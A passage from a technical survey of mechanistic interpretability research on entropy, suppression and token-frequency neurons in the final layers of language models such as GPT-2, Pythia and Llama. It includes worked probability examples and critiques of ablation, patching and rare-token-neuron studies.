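| All logits halved | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 1.08 | 0.33 |
| Full log-frequency shift (a = 1) | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 1.04 | 0.05 |
| Logits of both animals lowered by 1 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 1.07 | 0.19 |

Halving the logits, or multiplying them by any other positive factor, leaves "quokka" the most likely token. The frequency shift makes "the" the most likely, although entropy barely changes. A weaker shift, with *a* between about 0.46 and 0.58, would make "dog" the most likely. Suppressing the animals also makes "the" the most likely, but it keeps the odds of "quokka" against "dog" at five to three, whereas the frequency shift makes "dog" more likely than "quokka". Halving the logits, shifting by frequency and suppressing the animals all bring the output closer to the unigram distribution, so a smaller divergence doesn't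 by itself identify a frequency shift.

Rescaling, also called temperature scaling, has been a standard tool outside language modelling for years. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that it was the simplest and often the most effective way to correct the probabilities of a trained classifier. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove that multiplying the logits by b is the same as raising each probability to the power b and renormalising, and that a smaller b always means higher entropy unless all the tokens are tied. They also prove that, among all methods that multiply the logits by a matrix and add a constant vector, rescaling is the only one that never changes the top prediction. Adding a multiple of log frequency belongs to the same family, so it must change the top prediction for some inputs. They also show that, of all distributions with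 the required entropy, the rescaled one is closest to the original in KL divergence.

A model that only needs to be less sure therefore disturbs its prediction least by rescaling. Whether that reduces the loss depends on the error it has to correct. At the model's current scale, the derivative of the average loss with respect to b is

average loss − average entropy

If a model's loss exceeds the entropy of its predictions, the model is overconfident, and shrinking the logits lowers the loss. The corresponding test for a frequency shift compares the average log frequency of the tokens the model predicts with that of the tokens that follow. A model can pass one test and fail the other. For example, its overall confidence might be about right while it still gives too much probability to rare names. Rescaling alone wouldn't remove that bias, and correcting a bias towards years would require a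 suppression neuron.

The two effects overlap in real neurons. GPT-2's final LayerNorm adds its bias β after the division, so an entropy neuron shrinks everything in the logits except the part that comes from β. Kobayashi and colleagues showed that in GPT-2 Small this part roughly follows token frequency. The more the neuron shrinks the rest, the more the output depends on the bias. Suppose that in the example the bias supplied exactly the log frequencies. Halving only the rest of the logits would give "quokka" a probability of 0.26, "dog" 0.34 and "the" 0.40, so even this rescaling would change which token is most likely.

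An entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small therefore also causes a frequency shift. This probably helps explain why entropy neurons in that model change the divergence from the unigram distribution so much more than token frequency neurons do. The two effects are more clearly separated in Llama 2 7B, which has no final bias. Stolfo and colleagues ablated its final-layer neurons over 4,000 tokens and found a group whose ablation changed entropy considerably but rarely changed the top prediction.

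### Neuron 11.2378 and the cost of being wrong

The best evidence for hedging by a single neuron comes from neuron 11.2378, one of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small. Stolfo and colleagues capped its activation at its average and compared the loss on each token with and without the cap. Activation above the average slightly increased the loss on tokens the model had predicted well, but prevented much larger losses on tokens where the model was confidently wrong. For example, after "Mes" in one web text, the model wrongly assigns high probability to "otherapy", and the neuron reduces the resulting spike in loss. The strongest entropy neuron in Llama 2 7B, 31.3228, shows the same pattern.

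Lowering the probability of a strong favourite raises the loss slightly when the favourite is right and reduces it much more when the favourite is wrong. Almost any neuron that flattens the output would therefore produce this pattern, so the pattern doesn't show whether the neuron fires at the right moments. Unlike a frequency shift, rescaling all the logits helps equally with equally likely alternatives, whether they are common or rare words.

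The ablations in GPT-2 Medium by Baroni and colleagues give better evidence on this point. Mean ablation removes only a neuron's variation with context, and it increased the loss, so the three neurons there must raise and lower confidence in a way that improves predictions compared with holding them constant. For neuron 11.2378, the published plots show individual tokens, and it is hard to tell from them whether the decreases in loss outweigh the increases.

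### Repeated text and induction heads

Stolfo and colleagues also studied what makes entropy neurons fire, using repeated web text as they had for the token frequency neurons. In the second copy of the text, GPT-2 Small's loss and entropy fell steeply, and the average activation of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially. Clipping the activation of neuron 11.2378 to its mean from the first copy reduced output entropy by up to 70%. Clipping 11.584 or 11.2123 raised entropy slightly, so not every entropy neuron makes the model less confident in this setting.

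The 70% is relative to an entropy that is already low, and exact repeats carry little risk of a wrong prediction. Natural repeats are a fairer test. In 1,000 web texts that each contained a repeated sequence of six tokens, clipping 11.2378 lowered entropy by up to 20%. Another entropy neuron, 11.2870, fires strongly only on the first few tokens of a repetition, when copying is most likely to be wrong. Token frequency neuron 23.417 in Pythia 410M makes the model more confident on repeated text, which is the opposite of 11.2378's effect.

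Attention heads called induction heads do the copying. To test whether they drive the entropy neurons, Stolfo and colleagues forced the three strongest induction heads in GPT-2 Small to attend only to the first token of the text, which effectively switches them off. Switching off head 1 of layer 5 cut the average activation of neuron 11.2378 from about 9 to about 4. Switching off either of the other two alone made little difference, but switching off all three brought the neuron close to its level in the first copy. Switching off randomly chosen heads from the same layers had little effect.

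Replacing the output of the most important head with its average over the second copy removes information about which token to copy but keeps whatever is common to all repeated text. In a further experiment, this replacement lowered the activation of neuron 11.2378 only from about 9 to about 8, so the neuron responds mainly to a general signal that the text is repeating, and much less to the token being copied.

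How the signal reaches the neuron isn't settled. Adding the same average output during the first copy didn't activate the entropy neurons, so something else is also needed. For five of the six neurons, the induction heads had no especially strong direct effect, and in some cases they pushed against the observed change. One attention head in the last layer and the MLPs of layers 8 to 10 contributed more, and may convert the signal on its way.

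Repeated text is a narrower trigger than uncertainty in general. Training could produce a neuron that fires whenever text repeats because copying tends to make the model overconfident, even if the neuron doesn't estimate whether a particular copy is wrong. Later work, including *Context Copying Modulation*, studied the role of entropy neurons in copying, and *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) looked for them in models trained to follow instructions.

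## 2023 to 2026: whether late suppression calibrates, cleans up or does harm

Entropy neurons lower a model's confidence without singling out any token. Suppression neurons lower the probability of a particular set of tokens, often just when the model is about to predict one of them. Some attention heads and whole MLPs near the end of the network do something similar. Researchers have suggested that this late suppression calibrates the model by correcting some of the earlier layers' overconfidence, that it cleans up leftover features and tokens that can't come next, or that it does harm by suppressing right answers.

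The same component can both improve calibration and do harm. A neuron that improves calibration by lowering the model's confidence still raises the loss whenever the model's top prediction is right, so examples of it suppressing correct answers don't prove that it is defective. One has to weigh those increases against the reductions in loss on other text. Clean-up, by contrast, should mostly affect tokens that the model wasn't going to choose anyway.

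### Late components that oppose the prediction

Knowing what activates a neuron doesn't help much in working out its effect on the output. "Activates before years" would fit both a neuron that promotes years and one that suppresses them. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write explanations of what individual neurons respond to. OpenAI cautioned that these explanations cover only the text that activates a neuron, not its downstream effects. A neuron that activates on full stops, for instance, might help to capitalise the next word or to count sentences.

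In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues switched off attention layers in a language model while it recalled facts, and found that another layer often made up for part of the damage. They also found late MLPs that lowered the logit of the most likely token.

Late suppression can make a network seem to repair itself when a component is removed. Suppose an attention layer adds 4 to the right answer's logit and a late MLP responds by subtracting 1.5. If the attention layer is removed, the MLP no longer subtracts its 1.5, so the logit falls by only 2.5, even though no other component has taken over the missing layer's job. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) traced part of this effect to small sets of neurons that suppress a token less when other components stop promoting it. Another part came from the final LayerNorm, whose denominator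 changes when a component is missing.

The best-understood case of late suppression is an attention head. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied head 7 of layer 10 in GPT-2 Small. When earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, this head attends to the earlier appearance and lowers the token's logit. McDougall and colleagues argue that this improves calibration, because the earlier layers copy too readily. The head can act on any token in the text, whereas a suppression neuron always acts on the same set of tokens. But both tend to be active when the token they suppress is a likely candidate, and for the head there is a good explanation of why that would be useful.

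### Deleting and swapping layers

Lad and colleagues studied the final layers differently, by testing how much a model depends on each of its layers. In four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, they deleted one layer at a time or swapped two neighbouring layers, without retraining. The models kept 72 to 95% of their original prediction accuracy, and models with more layers held up better. Swapping two middle layers did less damage than deleting one.

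The ends of the network were more fragile. Deleting or moving the first layer ruined the predictions, which became very spread out. Swapping the last two layers did the same in Pythia but left GPT-2's predictions mostly intact. Lad and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 is more robust because it was trained with dropout and has fewer parameters per layer.

From these and other measurements they proposed four overlapping stages:

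| Stage | Proposed function | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine neighbouring tokens into words and names | Early attention goes mostly to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Build up features from the context | Probes find more information, but the logit lens shows little progress towards the final prediction |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn features into candidate tokens | Prediction neurons appear, and the logit lens starts to approach the final prediction |
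| Residual sharpening | Remove features that add noise to the prediction | Suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons, and MLP outputs are at their largest |

Part of the case for a separate last stage is where prediction and suppression neurons occur in the network. About 90% of the way through the layers, prediction neurons become less common, yet logit lens predictions keep getting closer to the final prediction, sometimes faster than before. Some other mechanism must be responsible, and suppression neurons are most common at this depth. The length of the MLP output vectors also grows with depth and peaks in the final layers of all 11 models.

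The name "residual sharpening" suggests clean-up, and *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the revised version of the paper, describes the last stage as suppressing irrelevant features. But in some models, including Pythia models, the entropy of the logit-lens prediction rises again in the last layers, which doesn't fit this description. Lad and colleagues interpret the rise as a sign that these layers reduce overconfidence, and they accept that suppression neurons could either do this or remove irrelevant features.

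None of these measurements isolates the suppression neurons. The last layer also contains entropy neurons and token frequency neurons, and either could cause the rise in entropy. Entropy neurons also have unusually large output weights, so they could account for some of the growth in MLP output. The deletion and swapping experiments remove or move whole layers, including their attention heads. GPT-2 also has more suppression neurons than prediction neurons in its final layers, but swapping its last two layers does little damage. A high share of suppression neurons therefore can't fully explain why Pythia's last layers are so sensitive.

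### Why suppression can sharpen or flatten a prediction

Counting neurons can't settle the matter either, because the same push can raise or lower entropy depending on the prediction it meets. Suppose that after "He was born in" a model gives "1912" a probability of 0.6, "London" 0.3 and "Paris" 0.1:

| Change | "1912" | "London" | "Paris" | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
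| "Paris" lowered by 1 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| "1912" lowered by 1 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 1.01 |
| "1912" lowered by 3 | 0.07 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.78 |

Suppressing a token sharpens the model's prediction if the token was already unlikely. If it was the most likely token, suppression flattens the prediction at first, but strong enough suppression makes the model confident in another token.

There is a general rule for small pushes. Let p be the total probability of the suppressed tokens. Let H_S be the entropy among those tokens once their probabilities have been rescaled to add up to one, and H_R the same for all the other tokens. Suppression raises the entropy of the whole prediction if

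log(p / (1 − p)) > H_S − H_R

and lowers it if the inequality points the other way. For a single suppressed token, H_S is zero. If the alternatives are spread out, with an H_R of 3 nats, suppressing any token with a probability above about 5% flattens the prediction.

Whole sets of tokens can behave quite differently. In the earlier example, a neuron rightly lowers the total probability of years from 80% to 60%. Suppose this probability is spread evenly over 50 possible years and the rest goes to a few words with an H_R of 1 nat. The entropy then falls from 3.83 to 3.42 nats, because probability moves from 50 equally likely years to a handful of words. The neuron would be correcting overconfidence in years, but someone looking only at entropy would conclude that it was sharpening the prediction.

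Skew and kurtosis identify suppression neurons from their weights, but they don't measure p or either entropy. Even someone who knew p and both entropies would still need to know how often the suppressed tokens are right. In the birthplace example, lowering the logit of "1912" by 1 reduces the average loss only if "1912" is right less than 48% of the time.

### The same neurons, run several times

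Looped models use the same weights in every pass, so the share of suppression neurons in a looped layer can't change from one pass to the next, although their activations can. Most of the looped models in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* have their prediction and suppression neurons in a final block that runs only once, but Ouro 1.4B runs all 24 of its layers four times, including those that contain these neurons.

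Training may explain the difference. Ouro's training loss sums the loss over its loops, so every loop has to end in a usable prediction. Neurons that adjust a prediction would therefore be useful at the end of each loop. In the other models, only the final block feeds the output, and that is where these neurons are. Both patterns fit the idea that suppression neurons adjust a prediction just before it is read out. They fit less well with a general need to clean up the residual stream at regular intervals.

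Ouro does seem to do some cleanup, but at the start of the loop, where its first layers undo the previous loop's prediction. In the later loops, the accuracy of multiple-choice answers read out with the logit lens drops over these layers, then recovers towards the end of the loop.

The paper also found no meaningful reduction in entropy across loops in the models it examined, though one might expect entropy to fall with every loop if suppression neurons mostly sharpened predictions. This is only weak evidence against sharpening, since the rest of the block also changes the prediction on each pass, and there is no reason for entropy to keep falling if each loop's prediction is already reasonably calibrated. Ablating the suppression neurons in one loop at a time would be more informative, and Ouro would be a good model for it.

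### Right answers that lose ground at the end

The most direct claim that late suppression does harm comes from *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026), which tested small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on counting letters. The models had to complete sentences such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The right answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, and the models did little better than the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered "1", while Llama models spread their answers almost evenly.

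A linear classifier trained on the hidden state at the word's last token recovered the letter count more than 80% of the time in most layers. At the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, the classifier was less accurate but could still partly recover the count. Datta and colleagues conclude that models often compute the right answer and then override it.

To find out where this happens, they applied the logit lens before and after each component in the last layers and measured

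gap = P(the model's answer) − P(the right answer)

| Component | Widening of the gap, Qwen2.5-3B | Widening of the gap, Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Second-to-last MLP | about 4 points | negligible |
| Final attention heads | about 9 points | about 0.2 points |
| Final MLP | about 8 points | about 7.5 points |

Datta and colleagues describe the final MLP as suppressing the right answer by 7.5 to 8% of the probability. The gap between the wrong and right answers doesn't quite measure suppression, because it also widens when the wrong answer gains probability from other tokens and the right answer's probability stays the same. In Qwen2.5-3B, the final layer reportedly raised the probability of the habitual (wrong) answer by about 30 points. If that figure and the 17-point widening come from the same samples, the right answer must also have gained about 13 points, so the final layer would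 have promoted the wrong answer more without suppressing the right one.

The choice of samples matters even more. These averages cover about 100 prompts per model, all of which the model got wrong. On each prompt, the wrong answer had to overtake the right one at some layer, so it isn't surprising that some late component widened the gap. The same MLP may well have helped on prompts that the model got right. Without those prompts, we can't tell whether the MLP does harm in general or usually hedges well and happened to favor the wrong answer on these.

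A second experiment partly avoids this problem. Datta and colleagues used activation patching, which means running the model on an altered prompt while replacing one component's output with its output from the original prompt. They kept only pairs in which the model favoured the right answer on the original prompt. In Qwen2.5-3B, one late attention head still pushed against the right answer, undoing 10 to 15% of the difference between the two prompts. This is some evidence that a component can oppose right answers even when the model gets them right, but the component is an attention head rather than a neuron, and one that hedges well would do the same.

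Falling back on "1" may also be a sensible policy that this test penalizes. If the count is garbled by the time it reaches the end of the prompt, a model lowers its expected loss by leaning towards whichever number is most common in similar training text. One could easily check whether that number is "1". Datta and colleagues found the same late pattern in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and in instruction-tuned versions, so it isn't limited to one small model. They didn't attribute any of these effects to individual neurons.

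### Harm without suppression

Late layers can also make a model answer wrongly without suppressing the right answer. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested six open models on prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The models preferred the right answer on only 45 to 58% of these prompts, compared with more than 90% when the negation was removed. Adding "not" almost always shifted their preference in the right direction, but often not far enough.

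The errors came mainly from attention heads in the middle and late layers that promoted words associated with the negated concept, such as "frog" after "amphibian". Zhou and colleagues switched these heads off by letting them attend only to the first token and the current one, from a chosen layer to the end of the network. With the best choice of layer, accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5 to 67.8% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 45.2 to 65.9% in Mistral 7B.

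They also tried skipping the later layers by reading the answer off with the logit lens. This helped less, with accuracy reaching 53.6% in Llama and 61.6% in Mistral. The difference hints that the late MLPs, which stay on when only attention is turned off, are useful for these prompts. This isn't conclusive, because the logit lens distorts predictions from earlier layers and the best layer differed between the two methods. Still, if late MLPs mainly pushed down right answers, skipping them too should have helped.

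Zhou and colleagues then studied how the models process negation when they answer correctly. A model could promote animals in general and suppress amphibians, or it could build a representation of "not an amphibian" that directly promotes mammals or birds. The researchers read the outputs of attention layers 10 to 18 through the logit lens and had another language model judge the ten most promoted and most suppressed tokens. In more than 80% of examples, at least one layer promoted something related to the whole negated phrase, such as "solid" for "not gas". In more than 30%, at least one suppressed words for the concept itself, such as "Europeans" for "not in Europe".

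Suppression therefore plays a real but smaller part. The comparison probably understates it slightly, because many more words are related to "not in Europe" than to "Europe", so the judge was more likely to find one by chance. The suppression here also comes from attention and peaks around layer 14 of Llama 3.1 8B, well before the suppression neurons in the last layers.

Zhou and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to split the outputs of the later MLPs, roughly layers 17 to 25, into features. They inspected about 50 features for each of 20 prompts and found 13 that made sense, spread over eight prompts. One of these promoted "Windows" after a request for operating systems that are not open source. The tokens these features promoted most were related to the answer, while the tokens they suppressed most were largely uninterpretable. This fits the 2022 finding by Geva and colleagues that MLPs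 mainly promote tokens, although the analysis doesn't cover the last few layers, where that finding broke down.

### A search for the suppressing layer

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, looked for a late MLP that suppresses wrong answers and didn't find one. Most of the paper is about how Qwen3-4B, a 36-layer model, trades off earlier against later rewards. For this search, they used a simpler task in which the model classified goals as short-term, such as cooking dinner for the family, or long-term, such as becoming a top chef.

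They took 160 pairs of such prompts and patched activations from one prompt into the other at the last token. Patching the whole residual stream had almost no effect before layer 20. Between layers 20 and 27, the answer switched to that of the patched-in prompt. The new answer's log probability rose early in this range, and the old answer's fell later. When patching in one direction, the old answer's log probability didn't reach 90% of its full drop until the last layer.

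When Rios-Sialer and colleagues patched only the attention outputs, the strongest attention layers raised the new answer at least four times as much as they lowered the old one. They concluded that something else must be suppressing the old answer and conjectured that it was the late MLPs. When they patched those, the MLPs had weaker effects than attention, and the main ones, in layers 27, 28 and 31, also mostly raised the new answer. In one direction, two of them slightly raised the old answer as well. They rejected their conjecture and attributed the late drop to many small contributions from both attention and MLPs.

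Softmax might explain much of the drop without any suppression. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and the old one starts with a probability of 0.98. Adding 4 to the new answer's logit makes the two almost equally likely. The new answer's log probability rises by 3.3, while the old answer's falls by only 0.7. If a later layer adds another 4, the new answer gains just 0.6 and the old one loses 3.4, so the later layer appears to suppress the old answer even though it only promotes the new one.

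This would also explain why single layers seemed only to promote. Each single-layer patch starts from a prompt on which the old answer dominates, so it behaves like the first of the two pushes. Measuring each of the two logits separately, relative to the average of all the other logits, would show whether any real suppression remains.

The last MLP is the exception. When "short" was the right answer, patching in this MLP's output from the right prompt made "short" less likely. When "long" was right, the same patch made "short" more likely. Both times it worked against the answer that the model was about to give, as one would expect if the layer offsets the model's leading answer, like the late MLPs in *The Hydra Effect*. Rios-Sialer and colleagues instead suggest that the layer does something specific to the word "short", and they don't rule out an artefact of the final normalisation. The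 model classified all 160 pairs correctly, so the experiment can show the harm done by such an offset but not any benefit.

The result rules out a single late MLP that does most of the suppression on this task. It is weaker evidence about individual suppression neurons, because each MLP output is the sum of thousands of neurons, and a few that suppress can be masked by many that promote. Patching also measures only what differs between the two prompts. A neuron that suppressed "short" and "long" equally on every prompt would have no effect in this experiment, even if it made the model noticeably less confident in both.

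### Where the freed probability goes

Suppressing a token does not by itself change the other tokens' relative probabilities, so if the most likely token is suppressed enough, the one that was already second replaces it.

In *Edits Without Abilities*, Hennara, Hreden and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 edit the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that reads images and text. The agent could not use gradients or run the model freely. It had six tasks, including transcribing handwriting and documents, and made most of its final edits in the last MLP layer, where it could calculate their effect on the next token exactly. Some of these edits were in effect new suppression or prediction neurons.

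In five of the six tasks, suppressing a wrong token promoted the next wrong one. On Arabic handwriting, wrong transcriptions tended to start with one unlikely token and continue in the same way, and suppressing those tokens led the model to make other kinds of error. On table extraction, suppressing about 70 markup tokens raised the logit of the space token by 17. Softmax can't cause that rise because it doesn't change logits. The model represents its entire vocabulary in only 1,024 dimensions, so an edit that changes the logits of 70 tokens also changes those of other tokens that share their directions. Natural suppression neurons have the same constraint, although training could have made their side effects harmless or useful.

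Matching the whole distribution of first tokens to the way correct transcriptions begin worked better. On English documents, where the first token largely decides whether the model writes web-page code or plain text, these edits cut the character error rate from 0.67 to 0.36. This is calibration in a fairly literal sense, and it required raising some tokens as well as lowering others. If trained models face the same problem, it would make sense for them to have both prediction and suppression neurons for related tokens, as GPT-2 does for years.

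Timing mattered as much as the choice of tokens. On the English documents, applying the push at every position changed the top token at about 1% of positions and made the transcriptions worse. Applying it only at the first token of the answer changed the top token at 0.05% of positions and improved the transcriptions. For Arabic documents, the agent built a gated neuron that acted only on the first token and only on pages of prose. A simple linear edit could not do this.

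One agent made these edits to one small model, and they are not direct evidence about the neurons that training produces. But they separate the direction of a push from the contexts in which it occurs, and only the direction is well documented for the suppression neurons in GPT-2 and Pythia.

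## 2025: how frequency-sensitive neurons form in training and how many there are

Most of the experiments described so far used finished models, so they don't show when these late neurons form in training or how many a model has. In 2025, researchers began to look for neurons that matter most when the next token is rare, and to follow them through training. In *Emergent Specialization*, Liu, Wang and Li (2025) searched the last layer of Pythia and GPT-2 models. Four months later, they changed several parts of the method in *Distributed Specialization* (2025). Liu alone wrote a shorter companion paper, *No Clustering, No Routing*.

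### Ranking neurons by their effect on rare tokens

All three papers use the total effect from Stolfo and colleagues, which is the average absolute change in loss after mean ablation. To find rare-token neurons, they average it only over positions where the next token is rare. They use 25,088 tokens of web text from C4, rank all the neurons in the last MLP by this effect, and plot effect against rank on log-log axes.

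In such a plot, a power law is a straight line:

log(effect) = β − κ log(rank)

For common tokens, *No Clustering, No Routing* found a good fit with κ = 1.84, so doubling the rank cuts the effect to about 28%. For rare tokens, the curve has three parts:

- In the plateau, the top-ranked neurons have a larger effect than the line predicts.
- In the power-law part, the effects follow the line.
- In the rapid-decay part, which contains most neurons, the effects fall faster than the line and soon become negligible.

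The name "plateau" is slightly misleading, because these neurons' effects fall with rank at least as steeply as those of neurons in the power-law part, though they start higher.

*Emergent Specialization* puts 1.7% of neurons in the plateau, about 11% in the power-law part and 87.4% in the rapid-decay part. At that share, Pythia 410M, which has 4,096 neurons in its last layer, would have about 70 plateau neurons. *Distributed Specialization* gives about 1%, or 60 to 100 neurons in most of its models, and *No Clustering, No Routing* counts only the top 15 to 20. All three estimates are small, but the number depends on where one fits the line and how far above it a neuron must lie.

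### What the second paper changed

| | May 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Rare tokens | Below the 50th percentile of frequency and correctly spelled | Below the 15th percentile, after removing the very rarest |
| Common tokens | No comparison | No plateau |
| Plateau | 1.7% of neurons | About 1% |
| Proposed organisation | A specialised subnetwork, likened to a separate memory system | Coordinated neurons without a separate module |

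Both papers found the three-part curve in both model families and report that the plateau neurons have unusual weights. The second paper's most important addition is the comparison with common tokens. Without it, the plateau could be what the top of any such ranking looks like.

The two papers define rare tokens differently, so a token at the 30th percentile is rare in the first and common in the second. This probably doesn't matter much, since *No Clustering, No Routing* splits tokens at the 50th percentile and also finds a plateau only for rare ones. Liu and colleagues also report similar results for several other cut-offs. They removed the rarest tokens from the second study because these behaved inconsistently, so the results may not apply to the tokens that are hardest for models.

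Comparing the shapes of the two curves doesn't show that different neurons are at the top of each. The same 50 neurons could have the largest effects on both rare and common tokens, with a somewhat larger lead over other neurons on rare ones. To show that they specialise in rare tokens, one would have to compare each neuron's rank by effect on rare tokens with its rank by effect on common tokens.

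*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) examined circuits, the sets of connections that a model needs for a task, in five Pythia models. The models had to copy a token from earlier in a sequence of random words drawn from one of four frequency bands, and the researchers searched for the circuit separately in each band. The circuits looked different, and those for rarer words were larger. But connections found in only one band also helped in the others, and in all models except the smallest, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of a circuit's performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this "phantom specialization". They treated each MLP as a single unit and used a task that doesn't require knowing rare words, so their result doesn't rule out specialised neurons. Researchers could run a similar test on neurons by ablating the rare-token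 neurons together and measuring the damage on common tokens.

### Whether rare-token neurons activate together

*Emergent Specialization* describes the rare-token neurons as a coordinated subnetwork. Its authors separated neurons that boost rare tokens from neurons that suppress them and compared their activations across contexts. Within each group, the average cosine similarity was about 0.41, compared with 0.03 for random neurons. The correlations in the paper's appendix, for groups of 50 neurons, are much weaker:

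| Model | Boosting neurons | Suppressing neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.028 | 0.045 | 0.011 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.036 | 0.052 | 0.007 |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.017 | 0.019 | 0.017 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.036 | 0.016 | −0.007 |

The two measures can differ this much because correlation subtracts each neuron's average activation first and cosine similarity doesn't. Two independent neurons that both have mean m and standard deviation s still have a cosine similarity of m² / (m² + s²), which is 0.41 when m is 0.83 times s. So the high cosine similarity may only mean that these neurons are active more often than random ones. The correlations are the better test, and they show weak coordination in Pythia and GPT-2 XL and almost none in the other two GPT-2 models. The correlations between rare-token neurons and other neurons are all within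 0.006 of zero, which gives little support to the paper's conclusion that rare-token neurons are less likely to activate when other neurons do.

The second paper relies on effective dimension, the number of principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance in a group's activations, divided by the number of neurons. It was 0.72 to 0.81 for rare-token neurons and 0.82 to 0.90 for random ones. Neurons whose activations are correlated need fewer components, but so do neurons with unequal variances. For example, if half of 100 independent neurons have ten times the variance of the rest, the high-variance half accounts for 91% of the total variance, and 23 more components bring it to 95%. The effective dimension is then 0.73 without any correlation. Choosing neurons by the effect of mean ablation tends to select those whose activations vary a lot, so a fair control group would need similar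 variances.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the neurons form modules. They connected rare-token neurons whose activations carry information about each other and measured modularity, which is high when a network splits into tightly connected groups. Modularity was 0.27 to 0.39 for rare-token neurons and 0.15 to 0.19 for random ones, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of five models, and Liu and colleagues concluded that the neurons are distributed. A conference abstract, also called *Distributed Specialization*, gives lower scores of 0.05 to 0.11, which are close to its random baseline.

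Even the low modularity scores don't rule out a module. The network contained only rare-token neurons, so the test could only show whether they split into smaller groups. If they all formed one tight module, modularity would be close to zero. A better test would include the other neurons in the layer. The papers also describe the neurons as "spatially distributed", but neurons in an MLP have no meaningful positions, since shuffling their order doesn't change the model.

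The attention experiments are somewhat better evidence against a dedicated pathway. In *No Clustering, No Routing*, removing the most important attention head changed the activation of plateau neurons by about 8%, hardly more than removing a random head. Removing all the heads in a layer reduced it by 42 to 45%. These are averages over ordinary text, which could hide a head that matters only in certain contexts. In GPT-2 Small, for instance, switching off one induction head more than halved the activation of entropy neuron 11.2378 on repeated text.

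*Darkness Visible* reports much stronger co-activation among five neurons in the last MLP of GPT-2 Small, whose output weights favour function words such as "the" and "and". At the 11.3% of positions where one of them, 11.2123, is strongly active, each of the five fires at least 90% of the time. Overlap, the number of positions where both neurons in a pair fire divided by the number where at least one does, ranges from 0.91 to 0.998 across pairs. Neurons that fire this often overlap a lot by chance, and two independent neurons that each fire 95% of the time would have an overlap of 0.90. At these positions the five neurons produce more than half of the MLP's output, measured by vector length, yet zeroing all five raises perplexity by only 0.2%.

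### Heavy-tailed weights

The two papers also compare the weights of rare-token neurons with those of random neurons. They put each group's weights in a matrix W, with one row of d entries per neuron, and compute the eigenvalues of W Wᵀ / d. Each eigenvalue measures how strongly the group's weights share a direction. A heavy-tailed spectrum has a few eigenvalues that are much larger than the rest.

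The Hill exponent measures this from the k largest eigenvalues, λ₁ to λ_k:

α = 1 / [(1/k) Σ log(λ_i / λ_k)], with i running from 1 to k

The sum adds the log ratios of each large eigenvalue to the smallest one included. When the eigenvalues are far apart, the average log ratio is high and α is low, so a lower exponent means a heavier tail. For eigenvalues of 8, 4, 2 and 1, α is about 1.0, while for 1.3, 1.2, 1.1 and 1 it is about 7.4.

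Across the five models in *Emergent Specialization*, α ranges from 1.57 to 4.30 for the rare-token groups and from 6.37 to 9.33 for random neurons. Liu and colleagues interpret this gap using Heavy-Tailed Self-Regularization, a theory that links heavy tails to learned structure. Under this theory, values below 2 usually count as heavy-tailed, and only three of the ten rare-token groups are that low, all of them groups of suppressing neurons in GPT-2 models.

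A simpler possible explanation is that a few of the neurons have very large weights, which would produce a few large eigenvalues even if the weights had nothing else in common. Neurons with large output weights tend to have large ablation effects, so the ranking probably selects them, and GPT-2's entropy neurons have exceptionally large weights. Comparing the rare-token neurons with random neurons of the same weight norm would show how much of the gap is due to weight size.

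### Rare-token neurons and token frequency neurons

Rare-token neurons are defined by the size of their effect on rare tokens, however they produce it, while token frequency neurons are defined by the share of their effect that runs through the frequency direction. Neither study by Liu, Wang and Li measures how many neurons meet both definitions, although *Emergent Specialization* is presented as an extension of the work by Stolfo and colleagues and also uses Pythia 410M.

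The overlap could be considerable, because a token frequency neuron should have an unusually large effect on the loss for rare tokens. A small frequency shift *a* changes the loss by about *a* times the average log frequency under the model's prediction minus the true token's log frequency. If the average is −5, the loss changes by −0.4*a* when the true token makes up 1% of the corpus, and by 8.8*a*, about 20 times as much, when it occurs once in a million tokens.

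The same is true of entropy neurons, which barely use the frequency direction in models without a final bias. Multiplying all the logits by 1 + c, for a small c, changes the loss by about c × (loss − entropy). With an entropy of 3 nats, this is 7c for a rare token with a loss of 10 nats and −c for a common token with a loss of 2 nats. An entropy neuron could therefore easily rank among the rare-token neurons without being a token frequency neuron, and so could a neuron with a strong effect on fragments of technical terms.

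A neuron can also meet only the frequency definition. Its mediated share is a ratio, which can be high even if the neuron's total effect is tiny. Or its activation might vary only before common words and stay near its average before rare ones, so mean ablation would hardly change the loss on rare tokens.

Some neurons in GPT-2 Small already have conflicting labels. *Darkness Visible* lists 11.2123 as one of its five function-word neurons and describes 11.584 and 11.2378 as a pair that suppresses wrong candidates, but Stolfo and colleagues study all three as entropy neurons. Entropy neurons write mostly in directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero, so the top tokens in their logit lists may be weak evidence of their function. Checking for overlap in Pythia 410M would only require calculating the frequency-mediated share for each neuron in the plateau.

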